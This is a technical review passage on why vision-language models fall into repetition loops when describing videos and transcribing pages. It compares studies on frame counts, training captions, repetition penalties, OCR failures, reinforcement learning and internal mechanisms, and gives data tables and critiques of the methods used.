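In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had ten open models describe 10,000 clips, each up to three minutes long, from public video collections. A program samples a fixed number of frames from each video, and the models take these in as vectors, as they do single images. The researchers tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 frames, always with greedy decoding.

They scored the descriptions in three ways. The repetition rate is the share of descriptions that repeat any sequence of five tokens. Repetition intensity is the share of tokens that duplicate an earlier one. An entropy score measures how evenly a description uses different tokens, and falls when a few dominate. The table gives the repetition rate at the lowest and highest frame counts.

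| Model | Language backbone | 8 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4Video | Llama 3 8B | 91% | 82% |
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 65% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, Video-Only | Qwen2 | 63% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | Qwen1.5-32B | 18% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Vicuna 7B | 15% | – |
| VideoLLaMA2 | Mistral 7B | 13% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | Vicuna 7B | 11% | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 9% | 7% |
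| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 8% | 11% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Qwen2 | 3% | 7% |

Two of the models have no repetition rate at 32 frames because the vectors exceeded their maximum input and the models produced no output. For the others, the number of frames made little difference to the rate in this range. Neither size nor backbone predicted the rate. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, repeated itself more than most of the smaller ones, and the three models built on Qwen3-8B had rates from 7% to 72% at 32 frames.

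### Most of the repetition is mild

These percentages are not comparable with the loop rates of reasoning models. A readable description of two men in a room counts as repetitive because it mentions "the man in the black jacket" several times, but Pipis and colleagues required 20 copies of a 30-token sequence. Cao and colleagues chose their threshold to catch the onset of repetition, and for five models they also report how the rate falls under stricter thresholds. The last column gives the share of descriptions that contained a repeat and reached the 1,024-token cap.

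| Model (32 frames) | Some 5-token sequence more than once | More than twice | More than four times | Reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, Video-Only | 58% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 72% | 32% | 9% | 23% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 82% | 47% | 11% | 17% |

Pipis and colleagues count an output as a loop only if a 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. Any such output also contains five-token sequences that appear at least 20 times, so at most 11% of ShareGPT4Video's descriptions and 9% of Molmo2's could count as loops. The true shares are probably lower, though the 1,024-token cap on output length also hides some loops, because a passage longer than about 52 tokens can't appear 20 times within it. When the researchers raised the cap to 4,096 tokens, outputs that had started to loop kept growing.

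Reaching the cap doesn't prove that a model is in a tight loop either. Molmo2 reached it in 23% of its descriptions, but only 9% contained a five-token sequence more than four times. The other descriptions that reached the cap may have repeated long passages a few times or just kept describing.

Heavy repetition makes descriptions longer without adding content. Descriptions with a sequence that appeared more than four times averaged 382 words, compared with 145 for those without repeats, but they contained slightly fewer distinct content words (65 against 67). One of them, generated by the Video-Only model, was about two puppies and a bowl. The puppies were described as sitting "in the corner, facing each other" five times, and between these mentions one of them was repeatedly described as going back to drink. Each sentence was grammatical and fitted the video.

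A model can apparently understand a video well enough to answer questions about it and still repeat itself when describing it. LLaVA-Video-7B and its Video-Only version also answered multiple-choice questions about the same clips. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 86.6% correctly for clips it had described without repeats and 83.6% for clips where it had repeated itself, while the Video-Only version scored about 85% on both groups.

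### Taking the video away

To test how much the video itself matters, Cao and colleagues kept the model, prompt and decoding fixed and changed only the visual input. They used a sample of 800 videos, so some rates differ slightly from those above. In separate conditions, the model received no video, black frames, frames of random noise, or a "static video" made of one frame repeated 16 times. The table shows the share of descriptions with any repeated five-token sequence.

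| Model | No video | Black | Noise | Static | 1 real frame | 16 real frames | 32 real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 56% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, Video-Only | 85% | 11% | 0% | 30% | 4% | 68% | 61% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 26% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 27% | 15% | 63% | 74% |

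Repetitive images do not seem to cause repetitive text. No model repeated itself more on the static video, the most repetitive input, than on 16 real frames, which supply the same number of vectors. Videos that led to repetitive descriptions were also no more uniform from frame to frame than the other videos.

For the three models that repeat themselves most, the repetition rate rose with the number of different frames, with most of the increase between one frame and eight. When the researchers gave the Video-Only model a random half of the vectors from 32 frames, its rate fell from 61% to 53%, and with a quarter of them, to 45%. Most of the repeated phrases identify someone again, as in "woman in the green shirt". A model that narrates frame by frame has to do this whenever the same person reappears, which may be why more material leads to more repetition.

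Length may explain part of this pattern. A black screen needs only a sentence or two, and a short text has few chances to repeat five tokens. Comparing descriptions cut to the same length would show how much of the effect remains.

When given no video, the two LLaVA-Video models invented a frame-by-frame narration and often repeated themselves. Adding 16 real frames reduced LLaVA-Video-7B's repetition rate from 56% to 7%. The other three models never repeated themselves without a video, but two of them were among the most repetitive with one. A test without images would therefore have been almost useless for predicting which of these models repeat themselves most on video.

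Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B are both built on Qwen3-8B, a text-only model that repeated itself on 46% of the same prompts. Neither vision-language model repeated itself without a video, but with 16 frames, Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 12% of prompts and Molmo2-8B on 63%. The training that turned the backbone into a video model evidently changed how much it repeats, and did so differently in each model.

The Video-Only model's attention to the video declined almost equally in repetitive and normal descriptions, so a general loss of attention to the video does not distinguish the two. The researchers measured the share of the model's attention that went to the video's vectors, averaged over all attention heads and layers. From the first 50 tokens to the last 50, this share fell from 19.3% to 9.6% for repetitive descriptions and from 19.0% to 9.5% for normal ones. An average over all heads could still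 miss a change in the few that locate the right frame.

### Frames out of order

Cao and colleagues also changed the sequence of frames by adding, removing or replacing one or two frames at random, reversing the whole sequence, or shuffling it. Repetition increased in most cases. Averaged over these changes, LLaVA-Video-7B's repetition rate rose by between 78% and 205% of its original value, depending on the number of frames, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by between 67% and 108%. Both models started from low rates, so the increases amount to several percentage points.

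A further test suggests that the content of the frames matters more than their quality. Replacing two of 32 frames with frames from a different video raised LLaVA-Video-7B's repetition rate from 8% to 17%. Blurring the same two frames, adding noise, compressing them heavily or masking part of them changed the rate by at most two percentage points. Sampling the video at double speed, in the right order, lowered the rate to 4%.

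In this model, adding two frames from the same video gave a rate of 18%, compared with 10% for an undisturbed sample of 34 frames. Removing two frames gave 10%, compared with 14% for an undisturbed sample of 30. In the Video-Only version, both adding and removing two frames left the rate slightly below the original 61%. Disturbing the sequence therefore raised the rate only for some changes and some models.

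The researchers attribute the increases to disrupted continuity between neighbouring frames. They measured how much each of eight changes altered the similarity of neighbouring frames inside the encoder, and found a correlation of 0.81 with the change in repetition. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the correlation depends on one change, shuffling, which reduced similarity more than eight times as much as any other change and was the only one that lowered repetition. Without shuffling, the correlation in the published figures drops to about −0.2. The positive correlation also fits their explanation poorly, since it means that repetition increased most where neighbouring frames stayed similar.

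### "Continues to"

Models often repeat stock phrases when they describe videos, and Cao and colleagues looked for these phrases in the models' training captions. They took 20,000 captions from each of six public collections. In the sample from LLaVA-Video-178K, which was used to train both LLaVA-Video models, "continues to" appeared 41,688 times, about twice per caption, and "the video continues" appeared 22,299 times. Per word, this collection used such phrases about four times as often as any of the others. The models probably learned the phrases from these captions.

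However, little can be inferred about a model from the overall repetitiveness of the collection it was trained on. The intensity score below is the share of words in a caption that repeat an earlier word in that caption.

| Training captions | Average words | Intensity of captions | Model | Repetition rate, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-178K | 1,055 | 0.677 | LLaVA-Video-7B | 5% |
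| LLaVA-Video-178K | 1,055 | 0.677 | LLaVA-Video-7B, Video-Only | 67% |
| ShareGPT4Video mix | 288 | 0.387 | ShareGPT4Video | 85% |
| ShareGPT4V | 144 | 0.370 | VideoLLaMA2 | 15% |
| LLaVA-Hound | 149 | 0.322 | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 8% |
| PixMo-Cap | 168 | 0.300 | Molmo2-8B | 69% |

Longer captions reuse more words, which inflates the repetition score for LLaVA-Video-178K, but its captions are more repetitive even at equal length. When captions were cut to their first 150 words, 26% of those in LLaVA-Video-178K contained a repeated five-token sequence, compared with 3% in the ShareGPT4Video mix.

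The two LLaVA-Video models trained on the same captions, but LLaVA-Video-7B was the least repetitive model in the study and the other was one of the most repetitive. Their training differed only in that LLaVA-Video-7B also learned from material other than video, which seems to have taught it a less repetitive style. Molmo2 trained on the least repetitive captions but had a repetition rate of 69%. Later training matters too. The LLaVA-NeXT model with preference training repeated itself in 8–11% of descriptions, compared with 15–18% for the version without it.

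Cao and colleagues propose that long training captions cause the repetition, because a model trained on captions of about 1,000 words learns to keep writing after it has described everything in the clip. As evidence, they report that the two LLaVA-Video models gave the end token an average probability of zero over the first 50 tokens and only 0.019 over the last 50. But a model that stops normally would also average about 0.02 over the last 50 if it gave the end token a probability near 1 at the final position and near 0 at the 49 before it. LLaVA-Video-7B's descriptions without repeats also averaged only 132 tokens, far below the length of its training captions. The researchers describe their evidence as observational and suggest retraining a model on captions of different lengths, which would be a much better test.

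### What a repetition penalty gains and costs

Most simple remedies, including raising the temperature, rewording the prompt and removing near-duplicate frames, had little effect on ShareGPT4Video. The exception was a repetition penalty. With 32 frames, a penalty of 1.1 reduced the repetition rate from 82% to 56%, and a penalty of 1.2 reduced it to 27%.

Cao and colleagues measured how much the penalties degraded the descriptions by running the Video-Only model with several of them at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. They scored each description with CLIPScore, which uses a separate model to estimate how well a text matches an image. They also had a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions about the video from the description alone.

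| Setting | Repetition rate | Reached the cap | CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 12% | 0.2323 | 63.9% |
| Sampling, no penalty | 60% | 20% | 0.2295 | 64.1% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.1 | 50% | 8% | 0.2284 | 62.3% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.2 | 36% | 0% | 0.2261 | 61.2% |
| Sampling, penalty 1.3 | 10% | 0% | 0.2196 | 59.5% |

Every increase in the repetition penalty made the descriptions less repetitive and less accurate. In one clip, greedy decoding wrote "in the black shirt" 13 times in 432 words. With a penalty of 1.3, the model wrote 417 words without such repeats, but it mentioned groceries and a phone that were not in the video. The penalty also makes correct words less likely to be reused, including some that a description of one man in a black shirt needs to repeat. Because the model wrote about as much as before, it had to use other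 content in their place.

A penalty of 1.2 seems a reasonable compromise for this model because it eliminated outputs that ran to the length cap and lowered CLIPScore by only 1.5% compared with sampling alone. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed any harm from the penalty. The model's own multiple-choice answers were the same at every penalty, because a one-letter answer contains nothing to repeat.

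Sampling alone did not help here, although it greatly reduces loops in most reasoning models. The share of descriptions that ran to the cap rose from 12% to 20%. When a description contained a repeat, the researchers gave the model four altered versions of the video in turn, which produced a description without repeats in 41% of these cases.

### Descriptions of single images

Nobody appears to have published a comparable loop rate for ordinary image description. The closest figures come from the video models when they received a single frame, and between 4% and 26% of those descriptions contained a repeated five-token sequence. Cao and colleagues also arranged 16 frames in a four-by-four grid as one image. The Video-Only model repeated itself in 54% of its descriptions of the grid, compared with 68% when it received the same frames as a video. A single image can therefore lead to considerable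 repetition if it contains a lot to describe.

*Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) measured repetition in diffusion models, which work on many positions of a text at once instead of writing it token by token. It used 500 photographs of everyday scenes and counted tokens identical to the one directly before. Repetition was severe when the models used a cache, a store of earlier calculations that speeds up generation. The cause may well differ from that of loops in other models.

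*DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes a system that captions medical images with Google's Gemma 3 27B. The team capped the output at 150 tokens, partly to prevent endless text. They didn't use a repetition penalty because medical terms such as "lesion" have to recur, and a penalty could push the model towards inaccurate synonyms. Instead, they used beam search with three candidates to avoid loops, though the older GPT-2 experiments showed that beam search offers only partial protection.

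### Page transcription since Nougat

Models that transcribe pages perform optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into text. Older OCR programs recognise characters line by line. Newer ones are often vision-language models, which can also reproduce tables, formulas and reading order but can get stuck repeating the same text.

*Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) reported the problem early. Its 350-million-parameter model converted pages of research papers into formatted text, using greedy decoding and a cap of 4,096 tokens. The model looped on 1.5% of the test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. In the simplest cases it repeated the last sentence or paragraph. Sometimes it alternated between two sentences with small changes, and in reference lists it sometimes numbered its repetitions.

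Loops usually followed a mistake. On one page from an old textbook, for example, the model wrote a comma instead of a dot and then began to loop. The researchers therefore replaced some tokens in the training text with random ones, to teach the model to continue correctly after a wrong token. This change reduced the number of failed pages by 32% on unfamiliar kinds of documents, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. This is more direct evidence that mistakes lead to loops than Chiang and Chen's comparisons of GPT-2's outputs, because the researchers changed the training and saw failures decrease.

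*LOCR* (2024) tested a follow-up model that also used the location of text on the page to guide its reading. The test covered 1,000 papers each from quantum physics and marketing, two fields outside the model's training data. In the model's better configuration, repetition caused failures on 1.3% of the physics pages and 1.8% of the marketing pages, an improvement on Nougat. The improvement was especially large on first pages, which tend to have more complicated layouts.

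Larger backbones and more training have not eliminated the problem. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* from FineBooks, a collaboration between Hugging Face and EleutherAI, tests models on 2,165 pages from six old natural history books, with existing expert transcriptions in English, German, French and Latin. Van Strien (2026) reports in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* that 19 of the 26 models on the leaderboard in November 2026 looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of pages. In 19 runs he examined more closely, the models looped on 749 of about 41,000 pages, or 1.8%.

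Other tests found similar rates, although they define repetition differently. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) counts an output as repetitive if fewer than 5% of its tokens are distinct. DeepSeek-OCR-2 failed on 0.1% to 1.3% of the paper's documents, depending on the language, mainly because of repetition. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) had general-purpose models correct the output of an older OCR program with the image in view. It used a loose rule, counting an output as a loop if a phrase of two to four words appeared at least three times. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped in 3.37% of cases and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B in 1.42%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The comparison between companies is uncertain because the models ran with different settings and on different systems.

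Rates of a few percent or less broadly support the argument that transcription is fairly safe from repetition. Many of the exceptions involve pages that do little to determine the transcript, or that contain repetition themselves.

### Blank pages, dotted lines and unfamiliar text

Van Strien describes a blank leaf from an 1881 Russian entomology journal. When transcribing it, the model OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times and stopped only when it reached the cap of 16,384 tokens. Three other models wrote the same sentence once for a blank page and then stopped.

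The sentence, a standard sample for typing and fonts, presumably came from the models' training data. All four models first erred by writing text where there was nothing to transcribe. The page had no next line, so OvisOCR2 then had only its own sentence to continue from. FineBooks notes that models differ most on blank and sparse pages, where some that read dense text well invent a lot of text.

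Training sets may contain too few blank pages. *olmOCR 2* (2025), which describes an open system for converting PDF files, reports that a bug had made the system's earlier training program skip every blank page. A model trained that way gets no examples in which the correct output is to stop at once.

Rows of dots are a second common trigger. They appear in tables of contents, indexes and forms, where they connect an entry to its page number or mark a space to fill in. Rednote-hilab, the developer of dots.ocr, warns in the model's documentation that continuous ellipses or underscores may make the output repeat endlessly, and suggests trying a different prompt if they do. On the old natural-history books, dots.ocr looped on 84 pages, or 3.9%. In the documentation for the model's successor, dots.mocr, dots-studio reports fewer failures but does not rule them out. *When Low CER is Not Enough*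 (2026) found the same trigger in historical documents from Uruguay. The models transcribed the pages correctly until they reached a long run of dots or similar punctuation, then never returned to the text.

In these cases repetition is the right output at first. A correct transcription of a dotted line may contain dozens of identical tokens, and the model has to stop after the right number, even though the text just before each dot looks the same. The repeated digits in LoopBench arose in a similar way. Tables with many empty cells pose the same difficulty, but the evidence that they cause loops is weaker. Van Strien found that a detection program often wrongly flags correct transcriptions of these tables as loops, and that large tables of numbers can reach a low cap on output length without looping.

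Unfamiliar material triggers repetition less reliably. Nougat, which was trained almost entirely on English papers, began repeating itself immediately on non-Latin scripts. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes a model from Tencent, also associates loops with uncertain or unfamiliar inputs. But OvisOCR2 rarely looped even though it read Thai poorly. *Typhoon OCR 2* (Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 320 pages, half of them in Thai. It scored 79.9 out of 100 on the English pages and only 14.7 on the Thai ones, yet it looped on just 3 pages in total.

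The requested output format also affects how often models loop. The first version of olmOCR wrote its transcriptions as JSON, a structured data format, and looped more often than with plainer output. Plainer output was just as accurate, and fewer pages needed a second attempt. *olmOCR 2* starts at a temperature of 0.1, which gives the best transcriptions, and raises it in steps up to 0.8 for pages that need to be retried.

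### How further training changes the rate

Nonesung and colleagues measured loops before and after each stage of training, which few developers do. They adapted two open page-reading models to Thai, first by supervised fine-tuning on about 420,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning. They count a page as looping if one line makes up more than half of a long output, if a short phrase appears at least 15 times in a row, or if the text compresses to less than 8% of its original size. *LightOnOCR* (2026) reports looping rates for another small model before and after reinforcement learning, using English pages and a looser compression threshold of 13%.

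| Model | Original model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon OCR 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Typhoon OCR 2, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| LightOnOCR-2, 1 billion parameters | – | 1.14% | 0.50% |

Fine-tuning made both Typhoon models much better at reading Thai, but it also made them loop more than three times as often. The developers had removed examples with heavy repetition from the older part of their training data, so repetitive examples are not an obvious cause. They did not test what caused the increase. The models may have learned to attempt Thai pages on which they had previously written little, which gave them more chances to loop.

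Loops can also enter the training data from a teacher model. LightOn trained an earlier version of its model on transcriptions written by the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. These were generally good, but some contained loops that LightOn had to correct before training.

Reinforcement learning reduced loops in all three models, each time with a reward that discouraged them, which a reward for correct answers alone does not do. A Typhoon output that reached the cap without an end token received no reward, even if it had transcribed part of the page correctly, and heavy repetition reduced the reward of any other output. The developers sampled the larger model at a temperature of 0.8. At first, 2.2% of its outputs reached the training cap, so there were failures to penalise. The share fell to 0.9% by the end of training.

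Reinforcement learning clearly reduced looping in the larger model, from an average of 10.3 pages out of 320 to 2.3, with four runs before training and four after. The smaller model improved less, but its training used different settings, so its size may not be the reason.

Some transcription failures involve no loops, so a falling loop rate does not measure them. Van Strien examined transcriptions of historical newspapers and found that 190 pages had reached a cap of 16,384 tokens. Fewer than half of these contained loops, and the others were dense pages with more text than the cap allowed. The fine-tuned Typhoon model stopped too early on a photographed page from a Thai textbook, writing only the page number. After reinforcement learning, it transcribed the page.

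## Which explanations carry over from text to images

Most explanations of looping come from research on text-only models. Vision-language models loop too, but not necessarily for the same reasons. An explanation carries over only if it makes a falsifiable prediction about vision-language models and the evidence supports that prediction.

| Proposed cause | Prediction for vision-language models |
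|---|---|
| The language backbone | Models with the same backbone loop at similar rates |
| Self-reinforcement | Loops show the same internal signs with and without an image |
| Loss of attention to the image | Looping outputs attend to the image less than normal outputs do |
| Hard steps | Illegible or empty input provokes loops, and hard questions cause more loops than easy ones |

### Same backbone, different loop rates

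A model's backbone is a poor guide to how often it loops. For instance, in the tests by Cao and colleagues, the three video models built on Qwen3-8B repeated themselves at very different rates.

Even light fine-tuning can make a model loop. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on visual puzzles in Turkish. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The best mixture of training data raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%, but with some mixtures, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated itself on up to 52% of the 400 test items.

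Larger models generated many of the training solutions after receiving the correct answer. Some solutions may therefore contain steps that the student could not have worked out from the picture. These would be hard steps in the sense of Pipis and colleagues. The study did not test this.

Training after the backbone stage therefore has a large effect on how often a model starts to loop. The backbone could still contain the mechanism that keeps a loop going, and two models could share that mechanism but start looping at very different rates.

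### What each layer adds to repeated tokens

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, looked for such mechanisms in models with and without image input. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, the attention part and then the feed-forward part each compute a list of the same length and add it to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore record exactly what each layer contributed at each token.

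The method compares these contributions from one copy of a repeated phrase to the next:

1. A program finds the shortest phrase whose copies cover more than half of the output. The length of the phrase gives the spacing for the comparison.
2. For each layer, the program compares what the layer adds at one token with what it adds one phrase-length later. If no phrase covers half of the output, it compares neighbouring tokens.
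3. It averages the differences over looping outputs and over normal outputs, and divides the first average by the second to get a ratio $a_l$ for layer $l$.
4. It raises the ratio if the looping average changes sharply over the next few layers:

$$\text{score}_l=a_l\left(1+\frac{e_l}{\bar e}\right)$$

Here $e_l$ measures that change, and $\bar e$ is its typical size in normal outputs. In the layer with the lowest score, successive copies receive unusually similar contributions.

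The lowest score fell in layers 0 to 3 in looping outputs and in layers 9 to 18 in normal outputs. This pattern appeared in a vision-language model, a text-only model and a reasoning model, as the self-reinforcement account predicts.

The researchers then took the 5% of residual stream values at the selected layer that had the highest difference scores in looping outputs and reduced them by about 73%. The table shows the loop rates of three vision-language models before and after this change. The researchers had deliberately provoked the loops, some through the image and some through the text.

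| Model | Through the image | Through the text, first set | Through the text, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 92% → 16% | 96% → 56% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 60% | 32% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 88% → 8% | 76% → 0% | – |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 57%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the eight conditions, from 85.5% to 28.5%. But the individual falls range from 4 to 100 points. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only 25 outputs per condition.

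The intervention reduced loop rates by an average of 85 percentage points when images provoked the loops and 40 points when text did. The difference is probably because the researchers used only image-provoked loops to choose the layer and the numbers to reduce. The intervention also reduced loops in text-only and reasoning models, for which the researchers chose the settings separately. It changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two percentage points in any of these models.

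The ratio may be low in the early layers partly because of the method. Early layers respond mostly to the token itself. In a loop, the program compares two occurrences of the same token, while in normal text it compares neighbouring tokens, which usually differ. The ratio should therefore be low in the early layers for any exact repetition, whether or not the model is stuck.

The researchers tried to rule this out with five requests for harmless repetition, in which the model described a picture and then wrote one word ten times. The profile of these outputs was close to that of normal text. But in the two examples they print, the repeated word makes up only about a third of the output, and the first step requires half. The program would therefore have compared neighbouring tokens, as it does for normal text.

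Swapping internal values gives somewhat better evidence. Replacing the selected values in looping runs with those from matching normal runs stopped 80% of the loops, while replacing an equal number of randomly chosen values stopped 40%. In the opposite test, adding the difference between looping and normal values to normal runs never produced a loop and cut the output to about two tokens. The selected values therefore seem to contribute to these loops but are not enough to cause one.

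These results apply most directly to induced loops. The study included only cases in which one or two tokens repeated at least ten times under greedy decoding, whereas video models tend to repeat whole phrases or sentences. The looping and normal runs also had different inputs, so the early-layer results may reflect that difference instead of the loop. Mahaut and Franzon had already found differences between natural and induced repetition in text-only models.

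### Natural loops in small reasoning models

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured spontaneous loops in the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which reason in writing about an image before they answer. The study used the developer's recommended sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.6, and capped answers at 16,384 tokens. An answer counted as a loop if it reached the cap and its last 6,000 characters compressed to less than 15% of their original size.

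In a sample of 1,536 questions about geometry, charts, science and spatial reasoning, the smaller model reached the cap on 48.3% and looped on 37.8%. The larger model reached the cap on 26.4% of 2,560 such questions and looped on 16.3%. Somewhat larger versions may have similar trouble. *Seeking in Space*, a 2026 benchmark of visual exploration, marks results as unreliable when more than 15% of a model's responses fail to finish properly. It marked the results of the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions as unreliable in most settings, but its count of failed responses includes exhausted budgets and time-outs as well as repetition.

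Fan and colleagues had an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, look for the cause by editing the models' weights and testing the results. In the smaller model, the agent compared internal states during repetitive reasoning with states at matching tokens in normal reasoning. This gave one direction $u$ per layer that distinguished the two. The agent then halved what the attention parts of layers 8 to 22 write along that direction:

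$$W'=W-\tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,(u^{\top}W)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream, and $u$ has length 1. Strengthening the direction made loops more common, and changing an unrelated direction by the same amount did not have the same benefit. In the larger model, two separate runs of the agent also ended with changes to attention outputs in the middle layers. The table shows the answers that reached the cap, with and without a loop, as shares of all answers.

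| Edit | Loops before | Loops after | Other capped answers before | Other capped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 37.8% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 33.9% |
| Larger model, first run | 17.1% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 16.8% |
| Larger model, second run | 16.3% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 12.8% |

In the smaller model, the edit removed most of the loops, but the share of answers that reached the cap fell only from 48.3% to 39.8%. When the model failed to finish, it now usually kept writing new text instead of looping. The mechanism that produces exact repetition therefore seems partly separate from whatever keeps the model from reaching an answer. This supports the view of Pipis and colleagues that self-reinforcement amplifies a problem that has another cause.

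The best evidence for a mechanism shared between text and images comes from an older edit of the same 0.8-billion-parameter model. A blog post describes how the same kind of agent removed a loop direction from the model's language part using only text, mostly mathematics. When Fan and colleagues tested that edit on images, it already removed most loops, and average accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 55.0%. Because the agent had seen no images, the edit must have changed something that sustains loops with or without them, though this result comes from a single small model.

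The studies disagree about where this mechanism is located. Zhang and colleagues point to the first few layers, and Fan and colleagues to the middle ones. Both groups inferred the location from interventions that reduced loops, but an intervention can break a loop far from where it started. Zhang and colleagues found that changing deeper layers could also suppress loops, though it reduced accuracy more.

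Copying may also occur when the output is an image. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) tested models that generate pictures one visual token at a time. When the researchers filled the top fifth of a picture with a single common token, the models tended to repeat that token in the rest. This could be a sensible prediction, though, because a picture with a uniform top fifth may well continue the same way, as a clear sky does.

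### The image's fading influence

Models often attend less to an image the longer they reason about it. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by steering its internal states. Attention moved from the image to the instruction, and hallucinations (claims the image does not support) became more common. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that multimodal reasoning models attend less to images than their non-reasoning base models do.

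Attention to the image falls partly because the image makes up a smaller share of the input with every token the model writes. *Qwen Look Again* (2025) presents this as a theorem, which assumes that attention is proportional to that share. But a trained model can attend strongly to a few image patches however long the text becomes, so attention doesn't have to fall as fast as the share does.

Less attention to the image also does not prove that the model has lost information it needs. Once it has written down a diagram's side lengths, it may not need the diagram again. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) tested this by removing the image at eight points in QVQ-72B-Preview's reasoning, and concluded that the model relies on the image less and less as the reasoning continues. *Remember-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning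 to counter the same tendency.

Showing the model the image again seems to help only a little. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), attention to the image fell to negligible levels, but showing it again improved results by only about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) disputes that fading attention is the main problem and names "divergent thinking" as a key cause of hallucination.

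These studies are about accuracy and hallucination, and a model can hallucinate without looping. Comparing repetitive and normal outputs from the same model is more relevant to loops. In the video model that Cao and colleagues examined, attention to the video fell by about half in both kinds of output. After repetition began, it fell from 15.4% to 10.0%, a smaller decline than in normal descriptions over the same number of tokens. The prediction that looping outputs attend to the image less is therefore wrong for that model, at least for the average over all attention heads.

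Fan and colleagues measured the image's influence on the text more directly. They gave the 0.8-billion-parameter model its own reasoning again, once with the real image and once with a plain grey one, and compared the probabilities of the tokens it had written:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(x_t\mid \text{real image},x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid \text{grey image},x_{<t})\Big]$$

A positive $A$ means the real image made the text more predictable. This advantage shrank as the reasoning grew longer and disappeared inside loops. The researchers describe the model as no longer using the image.

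The loop could have caused the disappearance. No probability can exceed 1, so each term in the sum is at most $-\log p(x_t\mid \text{grey image},x_{<t})$. The real image can add up to about 0.69 when the earlier text alone gives the next token a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.001 once the earlier copies have pushed that probability to 0.999. Any well-established loop would therefore bring $A$ close to zero, whatever had caused the loop.

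The decline before the loop is more interesting, but it could reflect long reasoning in general. Evidence from the larger model also suggests that restoring perception is not what ends loops. After the second editing run on that model, the agent concluded that its edit kept some answers from entering a loop but did not repair perception in answers already looping.

Loss of visual grounding is a more natural explanation for drift. A model that relies on its own earlier claims instead of the image can move steadily away from what the image shows without repeating a sentence.

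### Hard questions and empty images

The hard-step account applies when a model cannot tell many possible next steps apart. An illegible word could put a model in that position because it has many possible readings, but an empty page should not, because the right output is to stop.

The evidence on empty input is mixed, as we would expect under this interpretation. A blank page made one page-reading model loop but not three others. Cao and colleagues found that black or noisy frames caused far less repetition than real frames in the models most prone to repetition.

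Illegible or unfamiliar input does not reliably cause loops either. Nougat looped on unfamiliar scripts, but OvisOCR2 seldom did. A model that cannot read a word can guess or skip it instead of looping.

The explanation that hard problems cause repetition has better support in vision-language models. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) examined a base model's answers that reached the output limit. Most contained repetitive reasoning, typically on problems too hard for the model. The paper based this finding on reading the outputs and did not compare loop rates on easy and hard problems.

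Fan and colleagues tested six benchmarks and found loops most often on a version of MathVerse in which the problem appears only in the image, and on ScreenSpot-v2, where the model has to find the right place to click in a screenshot. The table compares ordinary reasoning with a procedure that ends the reasoning after 15,360 tokens and makes the model answer.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with a forced answer |
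|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, problem in the image | 0.8 billion | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| | 2 billion | 45.3% | 51.1% |
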